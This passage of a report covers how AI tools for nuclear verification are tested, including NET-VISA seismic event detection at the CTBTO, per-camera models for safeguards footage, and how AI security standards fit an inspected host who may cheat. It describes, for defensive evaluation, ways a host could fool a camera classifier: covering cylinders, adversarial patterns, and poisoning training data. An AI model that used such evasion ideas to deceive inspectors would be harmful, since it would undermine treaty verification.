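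Other remedies aim to change the reviewer's attitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of a tool, and cites evidence that their first experiences with it strongly affect how they use it later. New inspectors could start with a practice set in which the tool makes many errors, including misses, and see the correct answers afterwards. In the laboratory, giving people false feedback about their performance can reduce the effect of rarity. This would be a poor choice for an inspectorate, because its staff need to know how often they are wrong. Test frames can provide honest feedback instead.

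## The record of AI tools in operation: nuclear-test monitoring and camera review

A record of a tool in daily use can cover years of real data and reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But the evidence is observational, since nobody controls what happens, and there is often no independent way to find out the right answers. Analysts at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) have worked with a machine-learning program called NET-VISA since 2018. Nuclear inspectors in the European Union are introducing software that picks out surveillance footage for review, as the camera tool at the enrichment plant does.

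### From signals to a bulletin

At the end of 2025, the test-ban network had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of the certified stations, 73 monitor radioactivity and 220 record waves in the ground, the sea or the air.

The data centre in Vienna processes the waves in three steps. First, software examines each station's data separately and marks a detection wherever the signal rises well above the recent background. It also measures the signal's strength, direction and apparent speed. Next, in network processing, software works out which detections at different stations came from the same event, and uses them to work out where and when it happened. Finally, analysts correct the resulting list of events by deleting false ones, separating ones the software has merged, and adding ones it has missed.

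Automatic lists are ready one, four and six hours after the signals arrive, and the analysts' bulletin follows about two days after the event. Between January 2018 and April 2021, the analysts confirmed about 134 events a day. NET-VISA does only the second step, so it cannot find an event whose signals the first step missed.

### Rules and probabilities

The older program for network processing, Global Association, divides the Earth's surface into cells. For each cell, it takes a detection that could be the first signal from an event there, calculates when signals from the same event should have reached other stations, and collects the detections that match those times. This produces many overlapping candidate events. The program then applies further rules to select which to keep, and these rules depend on many settings that are difficult to tune.

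NET-VISA uses a probability model instead. Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA*, describe its parts: a prior for where events happen, models of how signals travel and which ones stations detect, and an algorithm that looks for the most probable explanation of the detections. In outline:

P(events and links | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections and links | events)

A link assigns a detection to an event. The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the events before anyone considers the signals. In *Seismic 2-D* (Arora and Russell, 2017), a simplified version of the model for other programmers to try, events occur at random at the same average rate everywhere on a sphere. The full model uses a map of past earthquakes and adds a small constant so no place has a probability of zero.

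The second factor depends mainly on:

- the chance that a station detects an event of a given size at a given distance
- how far the signal's time, direction and apparent speed differ from the predicted values
- how strong the signal should be
- how often the station produces false detections, or detections of the vibrations that trail behind a real signal.

For the differences in time, direction and speed, the model uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak:

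f(x) = (1 ÷ 2s) × exp(−|x − m| ÷ s)

Here x is the difference between the observed and predicted values, m is the typical difference at that station, and s measures the spread. Suppose a signal arrives one second later than predicted at a station where m is zero and s is one second. The density is then 0.5 × e⁻¹, or 0.18 per second. Suppose also that the station produces ten false detections an hour, or 0.0028 per second, and has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the event. The detection is then about 53 times as probable if it came from the event as if it were noise.

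A station that detects nothing also provides evidence. If it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the event, the absence of a signal multiplies the ratio by 0.2. Three matching detections and one missed detection give 53³ × 0.2, or about 30,000. The model combines this with the prior, and the program discards the event if the result is less than one.

NET-VISA starts its search by treating each detection as the first wave from a possible event. It moves detections between these candidate events and tries 100 random changes to each candidate's location, depth, time and size, keeping the best. It estimates most of the model's parameters from events that analysts have confirmed.

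### How the two programs compared

Early tests suggested a large improvement. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports 60 per cent fewer missed events, and Nimar Arora, one of NET-VISA's developers, reported that missed events fell by a factor of two to three with no increase in the rate of false events.

Results in operation were similar. Between July 2018 and July 2019, both programs processed the same detections. Global Association missed 30 per cent of the events in the analysts' final bulletin, and NET-VISA missed 14 per cent. About 56 per cent of the events on Global Association's list, and 53 per cent of those on NET-VISA's, did not appear in the bulletin.

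Many of those extra events may have been real. The final bulletin leaves out events that too few stations recorded, even if analysts have confirmed them. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, found that the share of confirmed events left out for such reasons rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 26 per cent in 2022, as more stations contributed. They also found that applying the bulletin's criteria to NET-VISA's output reduced its performance by 5 per cent. They proposed revising the criteria, which were set when the main concern was limiting the work for analysts and computers.

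The analysts' bulletin is also an imperfect standard because the analysts started from Global Association's list. In *NET-VISA*, Bondár, Arora and Le Bras considered the bulletin biased towards that list and used an American earthquake catalogue for comparison instead. But that catalogue has a higher magnitude threshold, so it is less useful for judging how well a program finds small events.

Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019) report a more independent test in *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*. They used 292 events from 2013 whose locations were known from other sources to within 5 kilometres.

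| List | Events found, out of 292 | Average location error for the 93 events on all three lists, km |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 126 | 19 |
| NET-VISA | 135 | 90 |
| Global Association | 99 | 75 |

NET-VISA found 41 events that Global Association missed, and missed only five that Global Association found. Its advantage over the analysts was smaller, 22 events against 13, and could be due to chance. None of the lists contained the remaining 144 events, many of which were presumably too small for a worldwide network to detect. NET-VISA's locations were also less accurate than Global Association's, although *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* reports that NET-VISA brought significant improvements in accuracy. Analysts can correct a poor location, but they may never look for an event that is missing from the list.

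Two analysts then went back over three days of their colleagues' finished work and examined 116 extra events that NET-VISA had proposed. They judged 42 to be real, and six of those met the criteria for the final bulletin. The bulletin had therefore been missing about two qualifying events a day, and anyone who treated it as complete would have counted some of NET-VISA's correct detections as errors.

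Since January 2018, all the analysts have reviewed NET-VISA's extra events after finishing Global Association's list. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared 1,200 days after this change with two earlier periods of the same length. The number of confirmed events rose by 4.6 per cent. The researchers included the second earlier period to help rule out other causes, such as a change in the number of earthquakes, but a comparison over time cannot rule them out completely.

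Daily use also revealed a weakness in estimating depth. NET-VISA's list contained many more events of magnitude 4 and above at depths of 100 to 300 kilometres, but the number of such events in the analysts' bulletin did not rise to match. Nobody can set off a bomb 100 kilometres underground, so if the program placed a shallow explosion that deep and the analysts did not correct it, the event would look natural.

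### North Korea's tests

Nuclear tests are the events that matter most, but they are far too rare to show which program is better. North Korea announced six between 2006 and 2017, and Global Association detected all of them. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, lists the magnitudes of the first three as 4.1, 4.5 and 4.9. The automatic location of the third test, in 2013, used data from 25 primary seismic stations. According to the CTBTO, the first automatic results for the 2017 test were ready about an hour after the explosion, and the analysts' bulletin came out two days later. Further analysis raised the estimated magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1.

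Detecting all six North Korean tests is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39 per cent, by the same 95 per cent calculation as for the camera tool. That calculation assumes the tests were independent and typical, but they all took place at one known site, and North Korea wanted the world to know about them. A state hiding a test would probably choose a smaller explosion somewhere else.

Experts worried that NET-VISA might reject an explosion in a place with no history of earthquakes, because its prior makes events there improbable. When the developers ran the program on data from 2013, North Korea's test that year scored 821.5, including a location term of −12.7. The score is a sum of logarithmic terms, so the location lowered it only slightly.

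The location term could matter for a weak event. Across all the events from 2013, it ranged from −4.4 to −23.8. If the other terms for a small explosion added up to 15, its total score in the most probable location would be 10.6, and NET-VISA would keep it. In the least probable location, the score would be −8.8, and NET-VISA would discard it. Le Bras and colleagues planned to use synthetic data to test two difficult cases, an explosion close to a large series of aftershocks and an explosion where the network is least sensitive. Evaluators would learn more about deliberate concealment from these tests than from another year of earthquakes.

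A dispute over an event in May 2010 shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards whether a nuclear test took place. Some stations had picked up radioactive traces that suggested a small North Korean test. *The Case of the 12 May 2010 Event in North Korea* notes that the network at first had no matching seismic detections. Two seismologists, Zhang and Wen, later reported evidence of a very small explosion, but scientists at Columbia University concluded that the reports of a test were a false alarm, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *North Korea’s 2017 Bomb Test Set Off Later Earthquakes, New Analysis Finds*. Without agreement on what happened, nobody can count the missing seismic detections as a success or a failure.

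### How NET-VISA gained acceptance

In *Trustworthy AI Systems* (2018), Elena Tomuta, then the data centre's head of software applications, described what the centre had learned about trust. The staff first had to decide what "better" meant. They measured how many true events the program found, how many of its events were false, and how accurately it located events and linked signals to them. They also had to decide what to accept as the truth.

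Tomuta also identified a bias in the training data, which consists mostly of natural events even though the network is meant to find man-made ones. Her answer was to allow for this in the model's design and to run targeted tests.

Some prospective users of NET-VISA objected that the model was "not physical" or a "black box". The data centre responded by letting them examine the code, explaining the model and how it handled individual events, and involving them in testing. NET-VISA is easier to explain than a neural network because each term in the model has a physical meaning. An analyst who doubts an event can see which station contributed most to its score.

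Even so, NET-VISA took a long time to gain acceptance. The project began in 2009, and the program first ran at the data centre in 2012. Ali and colleagues recommended making its list the analysts' starting point, and *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) described tests of the full series of automatic lists. The member states' technical working group approved the change in 2025. The CTBTO's annual report does not give a date for the switch.

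The earlier version retrained every week on about two months of confirmed events. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, explain that experts feared an error in training could disrupt operations. The approved version instead uses figures from about ten years of data. In a test on eight weeks of events, it found 78 per cent of the analysts' events, up from 77 per cent. A combined error measure, which counts a miss about ten times as heavily as a false event, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. This was only half the fall in the share of events missed, so the number of false events probably rose.

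The longer period may also make poisoning harder, although the experts' concern was reliability. States operate many of the stations. If a state altered a station's data for two months, the false data could make up all of the old version's training data for that station but less than 2 per cent of the new version's. Fixed figures also avoid the question of whether each weekly retraining needs a new review.

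Once analysts start from NET-VISA's list of events, their bulletin will be a less independent check on the program. They may accept its events too readily, as people in experiments did with other tools, and the bulletin would then match NET-VISA's list more often even if accuracy did not improve. The CTBTO could guard against this by having a second team analyse a few days of data each year without seeing NET-VISA's output.

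### A separate model for each camera

Camera review has a much shorter public record. In *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (2021), Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues at the IAEA and the European Commission presented software for reviewing safeguards footage. The Commission's Euratom inspectors check nuclear plants in the EU alongside the IAEA. IAEA staff and outside researchers also reported in 2021 on using deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for the same work.

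The Commission's Joint Research Centre developed a different approach, which lets inspectors train the models themselves. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues) describes an early version. The current tool is the Next Generation Model Trainer. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026), which has several IAEA co-authors, gives three reasons for the tool: no pretrained models exist for the relevant objects, the objects and activities of interest vary greatly between facilities, and labelling pictures takes a lot of time.

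Inspectors therefore train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest, such as the doorway through which cylinders leave the hall. A pretrained vision model first turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe shapes and textures, which it can do even though it has no category for a uranium cylinder. A small classifier then learns from the inspector's labels to sort these lists into "relevant" and "irrelevant". Because only the classifier needs training, this takes far fewer labels than training a whole network would.

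Two techniques reduce the labelling further. In active learning, the software selects pictures for the inspector to label, typically those it classifies with the least confidence. In label propagation, it copies a label to other pictures that look similar, so labelling one frame of an empty doorway may in effect label thousands.

Both techniques could fail if the host is hiding something. If a covered cylinder looks like the trolleys that pass every day, the software may copy the label "irrelevant" to it. If the classifier then gives the wrong answer with high confidence, active learning would not show the inspector the picture. Inspectors could reduce this risk by adding staged pictures of covered cylinders to the training set.

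A model for a single camera also only has to work in one place, so it avoids many of the problems that Sandia's models had with unfamiliar backgrounds. But good results at one doorway are weak evidence about results at another. A plant with 20 cameras and two areas of interest for each would need 40 models and 40 tests.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is exploring an alternative. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) analyze surveillance images with large pretrained models that handle several kinds of data. If this works well enough, inspectors may not need to train so many models.

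### What a 98 per cent reduction means

In its best-known result, the Model Trainer cut the number of events that needed a closer look from 700 to 11, or by 98 per cent, in one six-month period, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). Euratom inspectors are now introducing the tool across the EU. The models are first trained quickly on limited data, then tested with the inspectors over a long period.

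This reduction in workload is a substantial benefit, since Euratom's inspectors have thousands of hours of footage to review. But it does not measure how many relevant events a tool misses, because a tool that flagged nothing would cut the work by 100 per cent while missing every relevant event.

The Joint Research Centre also says that the tool still finds everything that matters. Suppose inspectors had checked all 700 events themselves and found that the 11 the tool selected were the only relevant ones. With 11 successes and no failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24 per cent. If only three of the 11 were relevant, it could be as high as 63 per cent. Results would be more informative if the inspectorates combined them across many cameras and published the number of relevant events as well as the number reviewed. The IAEA's programme for the safeguards symposium in November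 2026 gives no performance figures.

Inspectors could learn more by continuing to check the events that the tool dismisses. Checking all 689 events would take about 11.5 hours per half-year, at a minute each. That is manageable while a model is new, and it would directly measure the misses that a person can recognize. Checking a random sample of 50 would take less than an hour but reveal much less. If none of the 50 were relevant, about 40 of the 689 still could be.

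### Cases that leave no trace

In both settings, experts' answers are treated as correct. The CTBTO confirms 134 events a day, so it collects 300 in less than three days, while the enrichment plant would need 30 years to supply 300 relevant frames. The CTBTO can also partly check its experts against earthquake catalogues from other institutions. The network's data go to all the member states, whose specialists can reanalyse them, and the 2025 approval lets authorized users see NET-VISA's uncorrected list too. An Australian institution was therefore able to review the program and criticize the criteria for the bulletin.

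Safeguards footage is confidential, so outsiders cannot check it in the same way. The host keeps the only other record of cylinder movements. Euratom and the IAEA can compare their findings where both inspect the same plant, but if they use the same tool, they may miss the same events.

The two settings also differ in what a host can control. A state that tests a bomb can weaken the waves or hide them among other signals, but it can't stop them from reaching stations in other countries. At the enrichment plant, the host controls everything in front of the camera. NET-VISA's good record with natural events is therefore some evidence of how well it would detect explosions, since the waves travel in the same way, but a camera tool's record with routine movements is little evidence of how well it would detect disguised ones.

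Successful deception does not appear in either record. Suppose a host has found a way to hide cylinders that the tool never detects. The record will show no undeclared movements whether the host uses this method every week or never, so inspectors would learn no more from ten clean years than from one about whether the host was using it. A clean record would be evidence only against cheating that the tool could have detected.

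Old data can expose a deception after the fact. The CTBTO has about 30 years of archived data, and its staff used the 2013 data to test NET-VISA years later. Inspectorates could likewise run each new model on old footage from the enrichment plant. A later model might detect a disguise that the 2026 model missed, and the host cannot improve a disguise that has already been filmed.

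## Standards for testing AI and what they require of an inspection tool

The tests and records described so far don't establish how good an inspectorate's tool has to be. In many industries, a standard sets that minimum. A fire door has to hold for a stated time in a furnace to be sold as fire-resistant. AI standards rarely set such a pass mark. Most provide a vocabulary for describing problems, a process for developers to follow or a metric, leaving the developer or user to decide which results are good enough.

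A search of the main standards bodies' publications on AI testing up to August 2026 found nothing written for treaty verification. It covered NIST in the United States, ISO and IEC internationally, and ETSI, CEN and CENELEC in Europe. An inspectorate therefore has to borrow from standards for ordinary products, which mostly assume that the attacker is an outsider.

### Vocabularies and processes

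NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life when they happen. NIST intends it as a common vocabulary for other standards, and it does not require anyone to run a test. If two countries' laboratories tested the camera tool, shared terms would help a third government compare their reports.

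NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes a process in which an organisation works out what could go wrong with its AI system, chooses ways to measure the most important risks, tests before deployment and at intervals afterwards, and acts on the results. The organisation decides for itself how much risk to accept. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them does not affect how to test a camera tool.

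NIST has also proposed a standard for AI testing, but by August 2026 it had only a draft outline. The *Outline* puts specific test methods in an appendix because they vary widely and some are immature.

ISO and IEC have got further. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), numbered TS 42119-2, applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers list a system's risks and choose tests to match, so the result depends heavily on the list. If it contains only poor lighting and camera faults, testers can follow the process correctly without ever trying to deceive the tool. Two further parts would help. Part 3, on verification and validation, was still a draft in February 2026. Part 7, registered as a project in April 2025, will cover red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

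The most detailed list of duties is in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard numbered EN 304 223. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of its provisions bear directly on the camera tool:

- Developers shall test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and the organisation that uses it shall test it again before deployment.
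- Anyone who plans to use a released model shall rerun its evaluations. This would apply to a pretrained vision model.
- Developers shall publish hashes of the model components they supply, so that users can check them.
- Security testers should be independent and have skills relevant to the system.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again.

The IAEA already goes beyond the baseline on independence, because its vulnerability reviews use a different support programme from the one developing the device. ETSI recommends for retraining what Haddal and colleagues recommended for any modification, but it does not define a "major" update. An inspectorate would have to decide whether retraining on 50 new pictures of a repainted hall counts as one.

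ETSI also requires developers and users to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the standard does not say how to measure this or limit which attacks a system must withstand. It refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on checking compliance. In January, ETSI (2026) announced a further specification that sets out automated, continuing checks for systems that change through retraining, because one-off audits are no longer sufficient.

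ETSI's definition of a "data custodian" shows how badly an ordinary standard can fit verification. The term covers anyone who controls the permissions for, and the integrity of, data that an AI system needs, and the standard makes custodians partly responsible for protecting the system. A plant operator that supplies its own flow and weight readings would fit the definition, so an inspectorate that followed the standard literally would be asking the operator to help protect the system from the operator's own tampering.

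### Measuring robustness

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they perform when conditions change. Part 1 (2021) is an overview of methods. Part 2 (2023) covers mathematical proofs, such as the guarantees for small changes to an image. Part 3, ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical tests and is the closest to what an inspectorate needs. Voting on the draft has closed, but ISO's page still lists it as under development.

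The draft requires testers to describe the conditions in which the tool will work and list the changes it should tolerate. They then set a threshold for each kind of test, justify it in writing and run the test. If the result is better than the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect. Setting the threshold first guards against a developer deciding that a disappointing score is acceptable after seeing it. In a verification regime, the member states could agree on the threshold before anyone knew whose plant would do badly.

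But each organisation still chooses its own limit, and the draft's ways of comparing results with that limit have weaknesses. One method measures how far performance drops between normal and difficult conditions. Suppose the limit is a drop of 10 percentage points. Tool A catches 99 per cent of cylinders in normal light and 87 per cent in dim light, so it fails. Tool B catches 70 and 65 per cent, so it passes, although it misses 35 per cent of cylinders in dim light and tool A misses only 13 per cent. The draft treats performance and robustness separately, so an inspectorate would need a limit for each.

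Another method compares the share of failed test cases directly with the limit, without allowing for the size of the test. If the limit is 5 per cent and a tool catches all 20 staged movements, its measured failure rate is zero and it passes. But by the same calculation as the rule of three, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. An inspectorate should compare that upper bound with the limit instead.

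The clause on measuring adversarial robustness has only two sentences. It uses the share of inputs that a model gets wrong when an attacker can change each one by up to a fixed maximum. The draft does not say what the maximum should be, although this can decide the result. In the earlier example of the camera tool, roughly doubling the allowed change in scores raised the miss rate from about 50 to 100 per cent. The clause does not call for adaptive attacks. Its suggested methods include two standard ways of calculating small changes to an input, but these do not cover a change as large as adding a tarpaulin.

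The minimal pair, the draft's term for two test cases that differ only in the condition under test, is a more useful idea for inspectors. Testers could move the same cylinder along the same route twice, once bare and once under a cover. If the tool caught 59 of 60 bare movements but only 30 of the same 60 under a cover, the cover would be the obvious explanation. If the footage were unrelated, the tool might have missed the covered movements because they were farther from the camera.

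The draft also calls for a new check when a model moves to different hardware or software, since the move can change the model's arithmetic. Once the model is in use, the draft calls for regular tests on recent data, with more frequent tests for riskier uses. These provisions would suit a tool that the IAEA develops in Vienna and runs for years on a computer at a plant.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. The article also requires protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning, poisoning of pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

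These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the part of the law that standard covers. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18282, is meant to be such a standard for cybersecurity. Its clauses on testing for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria make it the most ambitious of the AI standards on deception. The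 public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute.

Guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, points to another draft, prEN 18229-2, for accuracy and robustness. DIN now also lists a separate project on accuracy, starting only on 4 August 2026.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. When a standard skips the vote, comments from the enquiry are left for the next version, so a weakness that a commenter points out could remain in the first published edition.

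Two features of the cybersecurity draft limit its use in verification. It aims at resilience against "unauthorized third parties", but the host is authorized to be in its own building and is a party to the agreement. The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided it justifies them in its documentation. That is sensible for a small company, but a government accused on the basis of the tool's results might not accept the omission of a test.

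The Act probably does not apply to the IAEA. The agency has legal immunities under agreements with its member states and with Austria, where it is based, and no EU authority could easily enforce the Act against it. The Act's express exemption for international organisations does not settle the question, because it covers only cooperation in law enforcement and justice.

The Act does apply to Euratom's inspectors, because they work for the European Commission and the Act covers EU institutions. But the duties in Article 15 apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes policing, border control, recruitment and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not nuclear safeguards, so software that picks out frames from a plant's cameras is probably not on it. For inspections between two nuclear-armed states, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence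 or national security purposes.

An inspectorate could adopt the European standards voluntarily, and the cybersecurity draft allows for use with systems that are not high-risk. European suppliers would then be working to familiar requirements, but the inspectorate would have to add the host to the list of possible attackers.

### Grading an attack by its effort

The Common Criteria, an older standard for computer security, grades products. It is published as ISO/IEC 15408, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, sets out the method for evaluators. Evaluators look for ways to defeat a product and give each successful attack points for the effort it takes. The easiest attack determines the product's rating.

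The table gives the range of points for each of five factors, with illustrative scores for two attacks on the camera tool. In the first, the attacker fixes a calculated pattern to a cylinder, which takes one expert up to two months and requires some restricted information about the model. In the second, the attacker throws a tarpaulin over the cylinder.

| Factor | Range of points | Pattern, by an outsider | Pattern, by the host | Tarpaulin, by the host |
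|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find, prepare and carry out the attack | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (none) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several purpose-built items) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
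| Total | | 26 | 16 | 0 |

A product is rated resistant to attackers with "high" potential, the top rating, if every successful attack the evaluators find scores at least 25 points. If the lowest-scoring attack totals 20 to 24 points, the product is rated resistant to attackers with "moderate" potential. A total of 14 to 19 gives a rating of "enhanced-basic", and 10 to 13 gives "basic". Below 10, the product gets no rating.

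A tool vulnerable to the printed pattern could therefore still get the top rating if only outsiders could use the pattern, but only the second-lowest if the host could, because the host has access to the hall. If the tarpaulin also worked, the tool would get no rating, however well it resisted patterns.

This is a good way to report a deception experiment because it shows what the testers needed to succeed as well as whether they did. It would also have distinguished between Johnston's seals, though his published times cover only carrying out an attack, and the Common Criteria also count the time needed to find and prepare one.

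The scale would need changes before an inspectorate could use it. An attack that takes seven months and experts in several fields scores at least 19 + 8 = 27, so a product with no easier weakness would get the top rating. A state whose building houses the camera for ten years could easily carry out such an attack. Expertise and equipment are also weak obstacles for a government. The risk of discovery may matter more. The Common Criteria include it only as part of access, but a version for verification could score it separately. For example, a state could easily put a tarpaulin in the hall, but it would have difficulty explaining why one appeared every time the records failed to balance.

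A Common Criteria certificate also depends on the assumptions behind the evaluation. The product's maker usually writes these in a document called the security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the conditions in which it will operate. If one of those conditions is that everyone in the hall is trustworthy, the camera tool could earn a high rating without being tested against any attack the host would use. Board delegates should therefore read the assumptions before the rating. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, though generally only for the less demanding levels of evaluation, and neither Russia nor China takes part.

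### Error rates for each kind of attack

Makers of face and fingerprint readers have a problem much like the inspector's: someone can try to fool the reader with a photograph, a mask or a false finger. Some of these tricks work much better than others. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test readers against them.

Testers first group the attacks by how someone makes them, so that printed photographs are one type and silicone masks another. For each type they calculate:

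attack error rate = attacks of that type accepted as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type

For attacks of similar difficulty, testers use the success rate of the most successful type, not the average across types. They also report how often the reader rejects genuine users, because a reader that rejected everyone would stop every attack.

For the camera tool, the types would be ways of hiding a cylinder, and an error would be a hidden movement that the tool fails to flag. Suppose testers stage 60 movements with each of four disguises. The tool misses 45 movements under a tarpaulin (75 per cent), 12 behind a trolley (20 per cent), 6 with a printed pattern (10 per cent) and 3 in dim light (5 per cent). The average miss rate is 27.5 per cent, but a host that knows which disguise works best will use the tarpaulin, so the inspector should plan for a miss rate of 75 per cent.

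The average is also easy to manipulate. If a developer added four disguises that never worked, with 60 movements each, the average would halve to about 14 per cent, while the highest rate would stay at 75 per cent.

Under the biometric standard, testers separately report non-responses, which are attempts where the reader returns no result. Inspectors could do the same. If a host shines a lamp into the lens and the software rejects the frame as unreadable, the tool has neither detected the cylinder nor misidentified it as something harmless. Counting such frames as successes would overstate the tool's performance, unless someone always looks at rejected frames.

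ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, but buyers have added their own. Google's rules for Android phones, for example, put a fingerprint or face reader in the strongest class only if it accepts no more than 7 per cent of spoofing attempts. A verification regime could also set its own pass mark. To show a miss rate below 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a tool would have to catch every one of 42 independent staged movements with each disguise.

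The highest rate among the tested disguises is not an upper limit, because a host can invent a disguise that the testers didn't think of. Face recognition systems have the same problem with new kinds of mask, but a phone maker can learn about these from thieves and researchers, whereas a host that found a good disguise would keep it secret.

The two older standards complement each other, because an effort score measures how much effort an attack takes and an error rate measures how often it works. The Board would learn far more from "One expert can prepare this disguise in two months, and it then hides 40 per cent of movements" than from either figure alone.

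### Guidance from the nuclear sector

Nuclear regulators have published principles for AI, but not tests. In September 2024 the British, Canadian and American regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which recommends matching the amount of care to the consequences if the AI fails and to how much autonomy it has. It also covers human factors, the design of the surrounding system and how to manage the AI over its lifetime.

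The paper is about safety and security at facilities that these regulators license. The operator of such a facility has good reason to want its tool for detecting pipe cracks to work. The IAEA's report on deploying AI in the nuclear power industry also focuses on plant owners and operators. Neither document helps much with an operator who wants the tool to fail, but the regulators' two factors apply well to inspection tools.

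*Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, by Murphy and Barr, is the closest thing to a framework for safeguards. It adapts a certification programme from the engineering association IEEE that assesses AI systems for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. For each of these, the programme lists goals, factors that help or hinder them, and the evidence an organisation should provide.

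To find out which goals matter in safeguards, they imagined a system in use in 2031. It would trace vehicles on satellite video to where they came from, search public records, social media and scientific papers about those places, and estimate the likelihood that a state was misusing a facility or diverting material. Fifteen specialists discussed it at an online workshop in September 2022.

The participants rated the system's likely effect on people as medium on average, but rated the social-media and public-records parts as high. They worried about false profiles, confusion between people who share a name, and the release of personal information. They chose goals for the IAEA and for its member states, and both lists included monitoring the system's behaviour. The IAEA would want to know how the system was behaving and whether it was biased, while states might fear misuse of the system and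 their data. Participants thought the IAEA already did much of what the goals require, such as human review and quality control.

The framework is useful because it addresses states' objections, which the technical standards hardly mention. One objection is that a tool might discriminate between countries. Suppose the camera tool raises false alarms on 1 per cent of frames from one country's plant and 3 per cent from another's. With 100,000 frames from each, inspectors would examine about 1,000 false alarms from the first plant and 3,000 from the second, and the second country might well ask for an explanation. Raising the alarm threshold at the second plant would even out the false alarms, but it would probably make the tool miss more cylinders there. An inspectorate would have to decide whether fairness means equal rates of false alarms or equal rates of misses.

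Murphy and Barr left metrics to future work, so their framework cannot yet settle such questions. All 15 participants came from the US Department of Energy's side of the field, and no state that might object to the tool took part. Their hypothetical system also goes further than the IAEA now allows, since the agency's January 2025 workshop ruled out AI that recommends safeguards conclusions. The programme they adapted treats trade-secret protection as an obstacle to transparency, which is a problem in an enrichment plant, where the host has a legitimate right to keep those secrets.

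### Three roles for the camera tool

The standards' requirements for the camera tool depend on which of three roles it has. In the first, it sorts the frames, and the inspector looks at all of them, starting with the most suspicious. In the second, it discards frames that nobody then looks at. In the third, its output supports a finding that the host has broken the agreement. In the regulators' terms, the tool has the most autonomy in the second role, and the consequences are gravest in the third.

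The table lists what each standard would require of an inspection tool. For the Common Criteria and ISO/IEC 30107-3, it uses the adapted versions suggested above, because the published versions don't cover such a tool.

| Standard or law | Sorting frames | Discarding frames unseen | Supporting a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | No test | No test | No test |
| NIST risk framework | Measures of delay, chosen by the user | Measures of misses, chosen by the user | Measures of false alarms, chosen by the user |
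| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Light testing, if delay is a minor risk | Thorough tests for misses | Thorough tests for false alarms |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Whether relevant frames stay near the top when conditions change | Rise in misses, against a limit the user sets | Rise in false alarms, against a limit the user sets |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security tests before release and before use | The same | The same |
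| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Common Criteria, adapted | Effort needed to push a frame down the order | Effort needed to get a frame discarded | Effort needed to plant a false frame |
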